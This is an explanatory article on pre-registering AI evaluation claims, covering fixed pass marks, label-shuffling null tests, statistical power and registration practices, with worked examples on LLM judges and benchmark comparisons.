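# Pre-registered tests of AI evaluation claims: fixed thresholds, null calibration and minimum detectable effects

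## Why a score does not settle a claim by itself

An AI evaluation claim is a statement about an AI system that rests on a measured score. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and researchers make them when they propose a new method. In pre-registered testing, researchers decide in advance what a score may count as evidence for. They fix the pass mark before the results exist, measure what score meaningless data would get, and compute the smallest effect their study could detect.

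Ordinary claims such as "this judge agrees with people on 70% of items" and "model B beats model A by 3 points" show why pre-registered tests are needed. The judge here is a language model that grades the outputs of other systems, and the points are percentage points on some test.

Suppose the judge and a group of people each picked the better answer in 200 pairs, and their picks matched on 140 pairs. Nobody can tell from the 70% alone whether the team set 70% as its standard before or after seeing the result, or what a worthless judge would have scored. If people preferred the first answer in 70% of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer would also score 70%. And 200 pairs may be too few to tell a judge whose true agreement rate is 70% from one whose rate is 65%.

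Suppose model A answers 70% of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 73%. To judge whether B is better, we also need to know whether anyone stated beforehand that a 3-point lead would be enough, how far apart two runs of the same model would have scored, and whether a test of 500 questions could have detected a real lead of 1 or 2 points.

### Benchmarks and judges

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric, or scoring rule, that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Each problem is one item, and the items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of problems that someone could have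 written.

Evaluators often use a language model as a judge for answers that a program cannot easily check, such as summaries or advice. They give the model the item, one or two answers and usually a written marking scheme, and it returns a grade or a preference. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the body formerly known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tells evaluators to check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample. A figure like "70% agreement" usually comes from such a check.

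Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching and 17.1% used a judge for at least part of the scoring. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why scores vary

A model's score depends on which questions are chosen, even if the model always gives the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Another, equally good set of 100 questions would typically shift each score by about 5, so B's lead of 2 means little. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.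 Two models can differ reliably on the benchmark but not on the wider population, which is what most people think "B beats A" refers to.

Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared answers to reworded questions with repeated answers to the same wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, rewording the question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did. On one benchmark, answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, disagreed in 6.6% of repeated samples and in 17.2% of answers to different wordings.

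Sampling also makes scores vary. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, reports running each of its models three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point. On one benchmark of 100 questions, though, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points, as large as the lead in the claim about model B. Turning off the randomness does not remove all of the variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* reports that repeated runs under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, still differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases. NAAIMES points to causes other than sampling, such as the way a provider batches requests.

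Running a test several times averages out random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. How much this helps depends on the claim. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 16 models on 99 programming problems and finds that, for the median model, repetition could narrow the uncertainty around a single model's score by at most 14%, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. Wang found that repetition helps more when two models answer the same questions and the analyst compares them question by question. Much of the effect of shared difficulty then cancels out, and the remaining uncertainty more often comes from random variation in the answers, which averaging over runs reduces a good deal.

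### The vocabulary of a statistical test

The standard error measures how much a score typically differs from its true value by chance. For a proportion *p* measured once on *n* items, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the judge, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. Wang calculates that if a model solves half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 4 points.

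A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, so the judge's interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew 200 fresh pairs and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the judge's true agreement rate.

The null hypothesis is the statement that the claimed effect is absent. For the models, it is that A and B are equally good at questions of this kind. A significance test compares the data with that hypothesis, and the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Treat the two models' scores as if they came from separate sets of 500 questions, and the p-value for a 3-point lead is about 0.29. In other words, two equally good models would end up 3 or more points apart, in one direction or the other, in about 29 of every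 100 such tests. By convention, researchers usually reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05. (A p-value of 0.29 does not mean a 29% probability that the models are equal, which is a common misreading.)

The importance of a small p-value depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose the judge matches people in 140 of 200 cases. If the null hypothesis is that it matches them half the time, as a coin flip would, the p-value is below one in a million. If the null hypothesis is that it matches them 65% of the time, the p-value is roughly 0.15.

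A false positive is a finding of an effect that does not exist, such as announcing that B is better when the two models are equal. A sound test with a cut-off of 0.05 makes this error in about 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true, but using LLM judges can push the rate well above that. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a common routine in which researchers check a judge against a small set of human ratings, report high agreement, and then run their tests on the judge's scores as though people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations this routine inflated false positives, and for many numeric measures of agreement the risk peaked where agreement counted as "almost perfect". Judges systematically favour some answers, such as longer ones. A slight bias towards one system can remain even when measured agreement is high and, over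 enough items, look like a real difference.

A false negative is the opposite error, in which B is better but the study fails to detect it. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. If B's true lead is 3 points, the test on two separate sets of 500 questions has a power of about 18%, so it would probably find no significant difference even though the claim is true. If the test of the judge has low power, a team could easily discard a judge that agrees with people more often than its null hypothesis allows.

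### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

These error rates hold only if the analyst chose the test before seeing the data. Suppose a team compares A and B on twenty benchmarks and the models are equally good on all of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the team has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If it publishes only that result, readers see a p-value below 0.05 and don't learn about the other nineteen tests.

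Bell and Kampman (2021) apply psychology's names for such habits to machine learning in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*. P-hacking is repeatedly analyzing the data until a result passes the cut-off. HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, is presenting a hypothesis drawn from the data as if it had come first. Their machine-learning example is a researcher who tests various ideas on a benchmark and publishes only the most promising.

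Researchers can report results selectively even when they don't use p-values. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of how often people share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can reach an accuracy close to 100%, because few posts get that many and "no" is nearly always the right answer. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and drop the second.

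Exploratory analysis looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, while confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) describes the usual view that exploration mainly tries to avoid false negatives and confirmation false positives, and that p-values carry their normal meaning only in confirmation. A team that browses its results and notices that B leads by 3 points on legal questions has found a hypothesis worth testing. To confirm it, the team needs legal questions it has not yet looked at. NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another.

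Pre-registration lets outsiders see the boundary, because researchers record their hypotheses, data, metric and decision rule, with proof of the date, before the results exist.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit participants, as Søgaard and colleagues note. Pre-registration in the modern sense began in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes a scheme that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran from 1976 to 1992. The clearest sign of what pre-registration can change comes from 55 large, publicly funded US heart trials, reviewed in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published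 before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, all of which had declared their outcomes in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Twelve of the later trials found significant benefits on some other heart-related measure, which their investigators might once have reported as the main result. A before-and-after comparison cannot exclude other causes, though the use of placebos, one obvious candidate, had hardly changed. Psychology followed after 2011, when a leading journal published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future, using methods much like those of ordinary studies. The first pre-registered psychology studies appeared on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, in 2012. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before there are any results. It is less clear whether this has reduced false positives in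 psychology. Wiseman and Watt cite a comparison in which 44% of pre-registered studies and 96% of others had significant results, but *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share of positive results among the pre-registered studies.

After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers held a workshop on pre-registration at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their proposal, NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that the field rewarded researchers for beating the best existing score, while negative results went unpublished and other groups wasted time repeating them. Under the workshop's model, authors submitted a paper with an experimental protocol but no results, reviewers assessed the argument and the design, and the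 experiments came after acceptance. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, hold 23 full papers, most of them on methods for problems such as object detection or video generation. Judging by the titles, none was about what a benchmark score can support. The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, still described machine learning as having little experience of pre-registration.

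Also in 2021, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for pre-registration in language-processing research in *Preregistering NLP research*. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared their own. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before an experiment about their hypotheses, how they will measure the outcome, which data they will use and how they will split them, and how they will analyse the results. They conceded that much language research starts from data that everyone has already seen. For such cases, they suggested confirming a finding on a new test set or pre-registering only the human evaluation of a system's output.

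Uptake of pre-registration was slow, and by 2023 Søgaard and colleagues, who also set out objections to it, could see no change in the field from the workshops. That year Hofman and colleagues proposed a pre-registration form for predictive models, with one part to fill in before training and the other before the final test. They interviewed researchers who had tried it on an example problem, and concluded that several might otherwise have produced biased estimates of performance. By July 2026 NAAIMES described pre-registration as best practice for AI evaluations. In its definition, which does not mention a pass mark, evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start work with the model.

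## Fixing the threshold before the results

A frozen threshold, also called a gate, is a pass mark that a team sets before any results exist and doesn't change afterwards. It constrains the team only if the plan also fixes every step from the raw replies to the verdict, so that two strangers with the same plan and replies would reach the same verdict. For a threshold of "at least 70% agreement", the plan also has to specify which pairs count, how to convert the judge's replies into picks, and how to handle a reply that contains no pick.

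The team writes down a procedure for collecting data, a statistic *T* to compute from them, a threshold *τ*, and a rule that gives the verdict "pass" if *T* ≥ *τ* and another named verdict if not. All four must be dated before the first result. The threshold can be a simple count. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) studies mistakes in law, internet standards and science that persist after official correction. A single AI model read and classified the cases, and further readings by the same model checked its work. The usual threshold, set in advance, was 27 of 30 randomly drawn cases.

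### What the plan has to fix

Suppose a team announces a pass mark of 70% for its judge and records nothing else. Three people pick the better answer in each of 200 pairs, and their majority pick is the standard. The judge matches it in 136 pairs and differs in 50. In the other 14, the program that extracts the judge's pick from its reply (the parser) finds none. The team had meant to count those as misses, which gives 136 of 200, or 68%, and a fail. Each row of the table shows a separate way to avoid that fail, starting from the original 68%.

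| What the plan left open | What the team does after seeing 68% | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Adds 50 pairs, of which the judge matches 40 | 176 of 250, 70.4% |
| Model version | Reruns the test on a newer release of the judge | 142 of 200, 71.0% |
| Prompt | Rewords the instructions and reruns the test | 141 of 200, 70.5% |
| Parser | Loosens the parser, which now finds a pick in all 14 replies, 8 of them matches | 144 of 200, 72.0% |
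| Metric | Counts a match with any one of the three people | 151 of 200, 75.5% |
| Exclusions | Drops 12 pairs as too close to call, of which the judge had matched 4 | 132 of 188, 70.2% |
| Missing answers | Drops the 14 unreadable replies | 136 of 186, 73.1% |
| Possible verdicts | Invents a new verdict, "substantially met" | 68.0%, as a success |
| Estimate or interval | Points out that the 95% interval runs from 61.5% to 74.5% | 68.0%, as "consistent with" the mark |

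The problem with these steps is that the team chose them after learning which options would pass. A team could defend most of them in print, and some would have been sensible if chosen beforehand. For example, it is reasonable to drop unreadable replies if the claim covers only the items where the judge makes a pick, or to count them as misses if someone plans to rely on the judge for every item.

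The last row matters even when nobody is trying to avoid an unfavorable result, because a plan that gives only the 70% threshold could mean either of two rules. If the estimate alone has to reach 70%, 140 matches in 200 are enough, and a judge whose true agreement rate is exactly 70% passes slightly more than half the time. If the lower end of the 95% interval has to reach 70%, the judge needs about 152 matches, and the same judge passes about 4% of the time. The first rule suits a team choosing a judge for a low-stakes task that can accept some error. The second suits a claim that the judge has been shown to agree with people at least 70% of the time.

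Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to record a dated model version rather than a family name such as "GPT-4", together with the date of access, because providers can change how a model behaves without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, the record should identify the exact file and any compression applied to it. The plan should also include the prompts word for word.

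Vaccaro also shows how quickly open choices multiply by testing whether language models share people's tendency to anchor, which means letting their estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions of one experiment, each defensible. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all of them anchor much as people do, and appear to have checked that the finding was robust.

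### When the plan breaks

Sometimes a team cannot follow its plan, for example because a provider withdraws the model or a tenth of the items turn out to have wrong reference answers. The team should then leave the original plan unchanged and add a dated entry recording what the plan required, what the team did instead, why, and whether anyone had already seen results. If the team can still compute the verdict under the original rule, it should report that too, so readers can tell whether the deviation changed the verdict.

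*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* lists its deviations from its plan in a table. One is substantial. The plan called for a lawyer to review the study's severity grades for legal errors, but two other AI systems did the review, and they could see the grades they were checking. Because the paper discloses this, readers can give the review less weight.

Teams can avoid some deviations by including rules for later changes in the plan, which Vaccaro's template allows through staged designs. For example, researchers might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to switching to harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. A change that someone thinks of only after seeing the pilot is still a deviation, even if it is sensible.

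### Proving the date

Outsiders also need evidence that the plan came before the results. Researchers usually provide it by filing the plan in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. The registry records the date and keeps its own copy, so it can show that this exact text existed by that day. Researchers can keep a registration private until they choose to release it, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations.

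A hash also lets a team commit to a plan without showing it. It is a short string computed from a file, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. The team publishes the string now and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match. The hash carries no date, so the team also needs an independent timestamp to show when the plan existed. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* used OpenTimestamps, a service that ties a hash to a block in the Bitcoin ledger. Since nobody can rewrite an old block unnoticed, the file must have existed by the time of that block.

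Many software teams would more naturally use a version-control commit, a saved snapshot of a project's files in a system such as Git. Git identifies each commit by a hash and attaches a date taken from the user's own computer. Someone who holds the only copy can set the clock back before committing, or rewrite the history afterwards. If a commit stays on the team's machines, outsiders can later see the exact text, but they have only the team's word for when it was written. Pushing the commit to a public host before the run helps if the host or other users keep independent records of what arrived and when.

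| Evidence | What it can establish | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | This text existed by this date | That no results existed yet |
| Hash alone | The text has not changed since the team published the hash | The date, unless someone else recorded it |
| Third-party timestamp of a hash | This text existed by this date | That no results existed yet, and that the team did not stamp several rival plans |
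| Self-held commit | Which text the team now presents as its plan | The date, and that the history is intact |

All of these records show that the plan existed by a certain date, but none shows that the results didn't exist yet. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that the Bitcoin block came before the first results for four steps of the study but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others, so the claim that the plan came first depends on the study's own logs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent what AI can do, says that its registration is timestamped before the manuscript went online. That order rules out a plan written after publication, but by itself it doesn't rule out one written after the analysis.

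### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

In a psychology experiment, the researcher usually registers the plan before the participants come to the laboratory. A released language model is available at any time, so a researcher can try prompts from Monday to Thursday and register the best one on Friday without the timestamps showing anything wrong. In June 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposed closing this gap by registering studies for a model that has not yet been released.

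The researcher first settles the whole procedure on current models, then registers it with a description of which future models will qualify, and runs the confirmatory test on the first qualifying release. For anyone without early access to that model, the release date sets an earliest possible date for the results, which a timestamp cannot do. This safeguard doesn't cover the developer's own staff. The protocol is meant for studies that use a language model as an instrument to label texts or judge answers. It doesn't suit a claim about one existing model, such as "B beats A", which has to be tested on unseen items instead.

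Most of the difficulty is in describing which models qualify. Thomas and colleagues want a stranger to be able to decide whether any new release counts. They recommend naming families of models, setting limits such as a price per token or a minimum benchmark score, and saying what happens if a company launches a new family. The plan also has to define an invalid answer and the rate of invalid answers at which the researcher gives up on a model and waits for another. In their own registration, they allowed one rerun of an invalid answer before dropping the item, and rejected any model with more than 50% invalid answers.

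The protocol relies on tuned configurations failing to transfer to a new model. A configuration is a prompt and its settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words. A phrase that pushes one model towards the wanted label may have no effect on another. The best of many configurations also usually did well partly by luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck with a new model.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. They ran 11 configurations, some with leading instructions and some with only technical changes, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the first task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The reviews predate widely available public language models, so the true share of AI text is taken to be zero, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model labelled at least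 3% of them as AI. In the second task, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days for 100 people and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day is lower about half the time, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

On the peer reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) failed on the next model. On the diaries, 32 of 44 failed (72.7%, 95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%). Both intervals are wide. The failure rate stayed at or above 60% when a simulated cheat chose either the configuration that had worked best on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. It stayed at or above 50% when the researchers analyzed each company's models separately.

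The results for individual configurations suggest that luck explains much of this. Only 44 of the 184 valid results on the diaries reached the 53% mark, so 76% missed it. A configuration that had just worked was almost as likely to miss the mark on the next model as one picked at random. Coin flips would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this low mark to catch small shifts. As they point out, a conventional one-sided test at the 0.05 level would need 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that. The peer reviews show more real transfer. Only 12% of their 197 valid results reached the mark, but 26% of the configurations that had reached it once did so again on the next model. The figure of roughly 73% is therefore a fair estimate of how often a selected false result would have disappeared in this setting, but a poor estimate of how often a new model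 is immune to a prompt that really biases the old one.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations, one on the peer reviews and six on the diaries, had produced hacks on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the model released just before the registration. Only one of the seven, on the diaries, still worked on Grok 4.20, so 6 of 7 (85.7%) were blocked, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 97%. A footnote in the paper discloses that the registration did not list GPT 5.4 among the pilot models because it was so new. Counting from the previous model, GPT 5.3, would have given five hacks, all of them blocked, so the conclusion does not depend on this choice.

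To check that the test did not also block real effects, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of cases, then measured how often an effect found on one model reappeared on the next. It reappeared about as often as when they measured again with the same model. The test requires waiting for a newer model, and for a registration on a random day the wait would have averaged 14.5 days. Waiting without registering would not give the same protection, since four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack.

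### Protocols and official guidance

Two proposals set out what a registration for AI work should contain. Vaccaro's position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers experiments in which language models stand in for human participants, for example in economic games. Under its template, researchers record the model version, prompts, main outcome, statistical test, decision rule and treatment of refusals, along with the version and prompt of any judge that scores the answers. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to check a finding on several models, they name all of them in advance and report the results for all of them. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarking less exposed to this kind of searching, because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. The comparison is fair, but researchers using a fixed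 test set still choose the prompt, the parser and how to treat missing answers.

PREP-Eval is broader and covers any evaluation of any AI system. Carro and colleagues, who include staff of the European Commission's AI Office and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote it with small teams particularly in mind. In the first three of its six phases, evaluators state the purpose and success criteria, choose and justify the methods and analysis, and draw up a project plan. They then submit everything to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately. In the last three phases, they collect the data, analyse them, and write a final report that explains every departure from the plan. A team that finds this too rigid can track its changes in a version-control system, but the protocol recommends registering at least twice, at the end of planning and at the end of the project.

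Registering an evaluation under PREP-Eval doesn't automatically fix its threshold. The success criteria in the first phase can include a pass mark, but the fifth phase invites evaluators to explore the data and adjust the analysis plan if they find unexpected patterns. Documenting such a change makes it visible but doesn't restore the error rates of the original test, so a team that wants a binding pass mark has to exempt it from that step. There is also little evidence yet of what the protocol achieves. Carro and colleagues give six worked examples, but five apply the protocol retrospectively to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical.

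Official bodies have asked for less. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft for comment, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. It does not mention pre-registration or pass marks.

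NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance, which builds on that draft, endorses pre-registration in its glossary but doesn't include it in the steps for an evaluation. Those steps do include several parts of a frozen plan. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they build or run the evaluation. They should split the items into three sets, with a handful for trying things out, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. They should also log every setting they tried and record the exact version of the code. The guidance lets evaluators refine a marking scheme after reading early outputs, but with a frozen threshold, they have to finish doing so before anyone scores the final set.

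Carro and colleagues cite an earlier set of recommendations that calls pre-registration a gold standard. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up evaluations without losing quality. They add that these sources give little detail on how to do it.

Public records show almost no pre-registration of AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined several public databases into standard records of 635 benchmarks, with a field for a link to a pre-registration. The field was empty for every benchmark, so a reader of these records would have found no registered plan to compare with a score. Some evaluations may still have been registered, because the system gathers what benchmark papers, leaderboards and repositories already publish, and its records are sparse in general. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation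 that the scheme covers.

### Objections and replies

Much of machine learning consists of trying things until something works, so a plan fixed in advance seems a poor fit. Søgaard and colleagues raise the concern that pre-registration could tilt language research towards confirmatory work and make researchers less willing to take risks. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore freely, provided they label that work as exploratory. A surprising result is more credible if researchers call it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up than if they present it as predicted all along. Hofman and colleagues' two-part form follows the same principle. This answer is convincing as long as researchers still have untouched data to test on, but with public benchmarks they often don't.

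Registration is useful even when experiments are cheap, because low cost lets researchers try many configurations before choosing one to publish. Vaccaro cites an economics paper by Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. On this view, anyone who doubts a result can rerun the published code. But rerunning the code reproduces only the configuration the researchers chose and doesn't show which ones they abandoned. Reviewers with little time would have to check for those, while the researchers already know what they tried.

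The objection that people can game a registration is harder to answer. They can run the study before registering it, or register several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher can still sign it. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages running the study first, because reviewers may demand changes to the plan that are hard to make once the study is finished. Thomas and colleagues say the registries guard against multiple plans, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo. These measures make cheating harder and more likely to be exposed. Registering a study of an unreleased model is the only method described here that makes it impossible for most people to see results before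 registering, and it works only for some kinds of study.

Registration also doesn't make a measure valid. If the people who supplied the standard tended to prefer longer answers, a judge could pass a pre-registered 70% threshold by preferring them too. The threshold itself can also be a mistake, for instance if it is higher than any instrument could reach. Defenders of pre-registration mostly accept this. PREP-Eval requires evaluators to justify their methods before they register, which at least lets others criticize the reasoning. A related complaint is that any single registered configuration is an arbitrary choice among thousands. Vaccaro has a better reply to this complaint, which is to register the whole set of models and prompts together with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

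Finally, registration does not change people's incentives. Commercial developers have strong reasons to report the tests on which their systems do well, and Carro and colleagues find that the largest ones disclose very little in recent documents about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. If a registry is voluntary, they can choose not to use it. In medicine, most countries require researchers to register a clinical trial and its analysis plan in advance. The evidence from large heart trials is clearer than the evidence from psychology, where many journals only encourage registration. For AI, Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors to justify an unregistered study and funders to consider making registration a condition of grants. Thomas and colleagues hope for voluntary adoption, since researchers often want to move to the newest model anyway. *Reproducibility* (2025)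 favours a mandate, even though registration can add stress and lengthen projects. When it appeared in October 2025, AI research venues did not require registration, and a mandate would need both the venues and their reviewers to agree.

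## Comparing a score with shuffled labels

A frozen threshold stops a team from moving the pass mark, but a worthless judge might still reach it. To find out how easily, the team can apply its scoring procedure to a null, a version of the data or the test in which the claimed effect is absent by construction. For example, the team can show the judge two identical answers, so that neither is better. The team can also create a null without running the judge again by randomly shuffling the existing labels among the items, which breaks any link between a label and its item. Null calibration means comparing a score with the scores from such a null, or using those scores to set the threshold.

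### The algorithm

Suppose people and a judge have each picked the better answer in the same set of pairs.

1. Compute the real score, here the share of pairs on which the judge and the people agree.
2. Shuffle the people's picks among the pairs and leave the judge's picks where they are.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* shuffled scores.
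5. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

If 18 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, *p* is 19/1,000, or 0.019.

This test makes no assumption about the shape of any distribution, but it requires exchangeability, which means that if the claimed effect is absent, every reassignment the shuffle can produce is as probable as the real one. The real score is then one of *B* + 1 scores in random order, so the probability that it ranks in the top 5% is at most 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the real arrangement. Without it, a team whose shuffles all scored lower than the real arrangement would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

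With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). This is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.0001 with 9,999. A team that tests 100 results and requires *p* ≤ 0.0005 for each needs at least 1,999 shuffles, or no result can pass. A p-value at the minimum means only that no shuffle reached the real score. One study may report 0.0001 and another 0.002 only because the first ran more shuffles.

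### A threshold that meaningless labels can meet

Suppose people prefer the second answer in 76 of 100 pairs, the judge picks the second answer in 80, and the frozen threshold is 70% agreement. If we shuffle the human labels, they and the judge will both favor the second answer in an average of 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8% of pairs and the first in 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8%. Even though the shuffled labels are meaningless, they agree with the judge in 65.6% of pairs on average.

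The exact distribution is easy to work out. Let *k* be the number of pairs in which both pick the first answer. People picked it 24 times and the judge 20 times, so they disagree on (24 − *k*) + (20 − *k*) pairs and agree on 56 + 2*k*. Shuffling amounts to drawing 20 pairs at random from 100, of which 24 are marked, so *k* follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*k*) = C(24, *k*) × C(76, 20 − *k*) / C(100, 20)

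Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The average of *k* is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 1.72, so agreement has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Agreement reaches 70% only when *k* is at least 7.

| Threshold | Shuffles that reach it | Cohen's kappa at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.9% | 0.13 |
| 72% | 6.1% | 0.19 |
| 74% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| 76% | 0.4% | 0.30 |

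Meaningless labels meet the 70% threshold about one time in six. A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation would give an estimate of one in ten, because the curve is continuous while agreement moves in steps of 2 points. To keep false passes below 5%, the team needs a threshold of 74%.

The team could not have written 74% into its plan because that figure depends on how often the judge picks the second answer. It could instead have fixed a rule, such as requiring at least 70% agreement and *p* ≤ 0.05 in 9,999 shuffles with a stated random seed.

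The last column of the table rescales agreement so that the shuffled average becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. Only one straight-line rescaling does this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the shuffled average, it is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

At 70% agreement, kappa is 4.4/34.4, or 0.13. Kappa corrects for the average agreement expected by chance, but not for how much chance agreement varies. In this example, kappas from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of 0.10, and 15.9% of them reach 0.13. Switching from raw agreement to kappa doesn't change the p-value, because the rescaling preserves the order of the scores.

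Shuffling the labels also exposes a judge that always picks the second answer. The judge agrees with people on 76% of these pairs, but agreement stays at 76% in every shuffle, so its kappa is 0 and its p-value is 1.

### What a shuffle has to keep

A shuffle should break the link the claim is about and keep everything else that could raise the score. The shuffle above keeps the totals, 76 and 80. Other data have more structure to keep, and a shuffle that destroys that structure makes the null too easy to beat.

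Suppose 50 of the pairs are solutions to maths problems and 50 are poems. People prefer the second answer in 45 of the maths pairs and 5 of the poetry pairs. The judge also picks the second answer in 45 maths pairs and 5 poetry pairs, but chooses those pairs at random. On average, the judge and people will agree on 82% of pairs. If the team shuffles all 100 labels together, shuffled agreement averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the judge appears to pass by a huge margin. If the team shuffles labels only within each subject, shuffled agreement averages 82%, so the judge does no better than chance within each subject. The right shuffle depends on the claim. Knowing which system writes better poetry may be enough to predict people's picks on this mixture, but it isn't evidence that the judge can tell a good poem from a bad one. A free shuffle can also make results look stronger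 than they are in practice. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, a study of safety classifiers, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that 17 of 19 test conditions passed for one model and 12 for the other under a free shuffle, but only 6 and 7 passed under a shuffle among texts of similar length.

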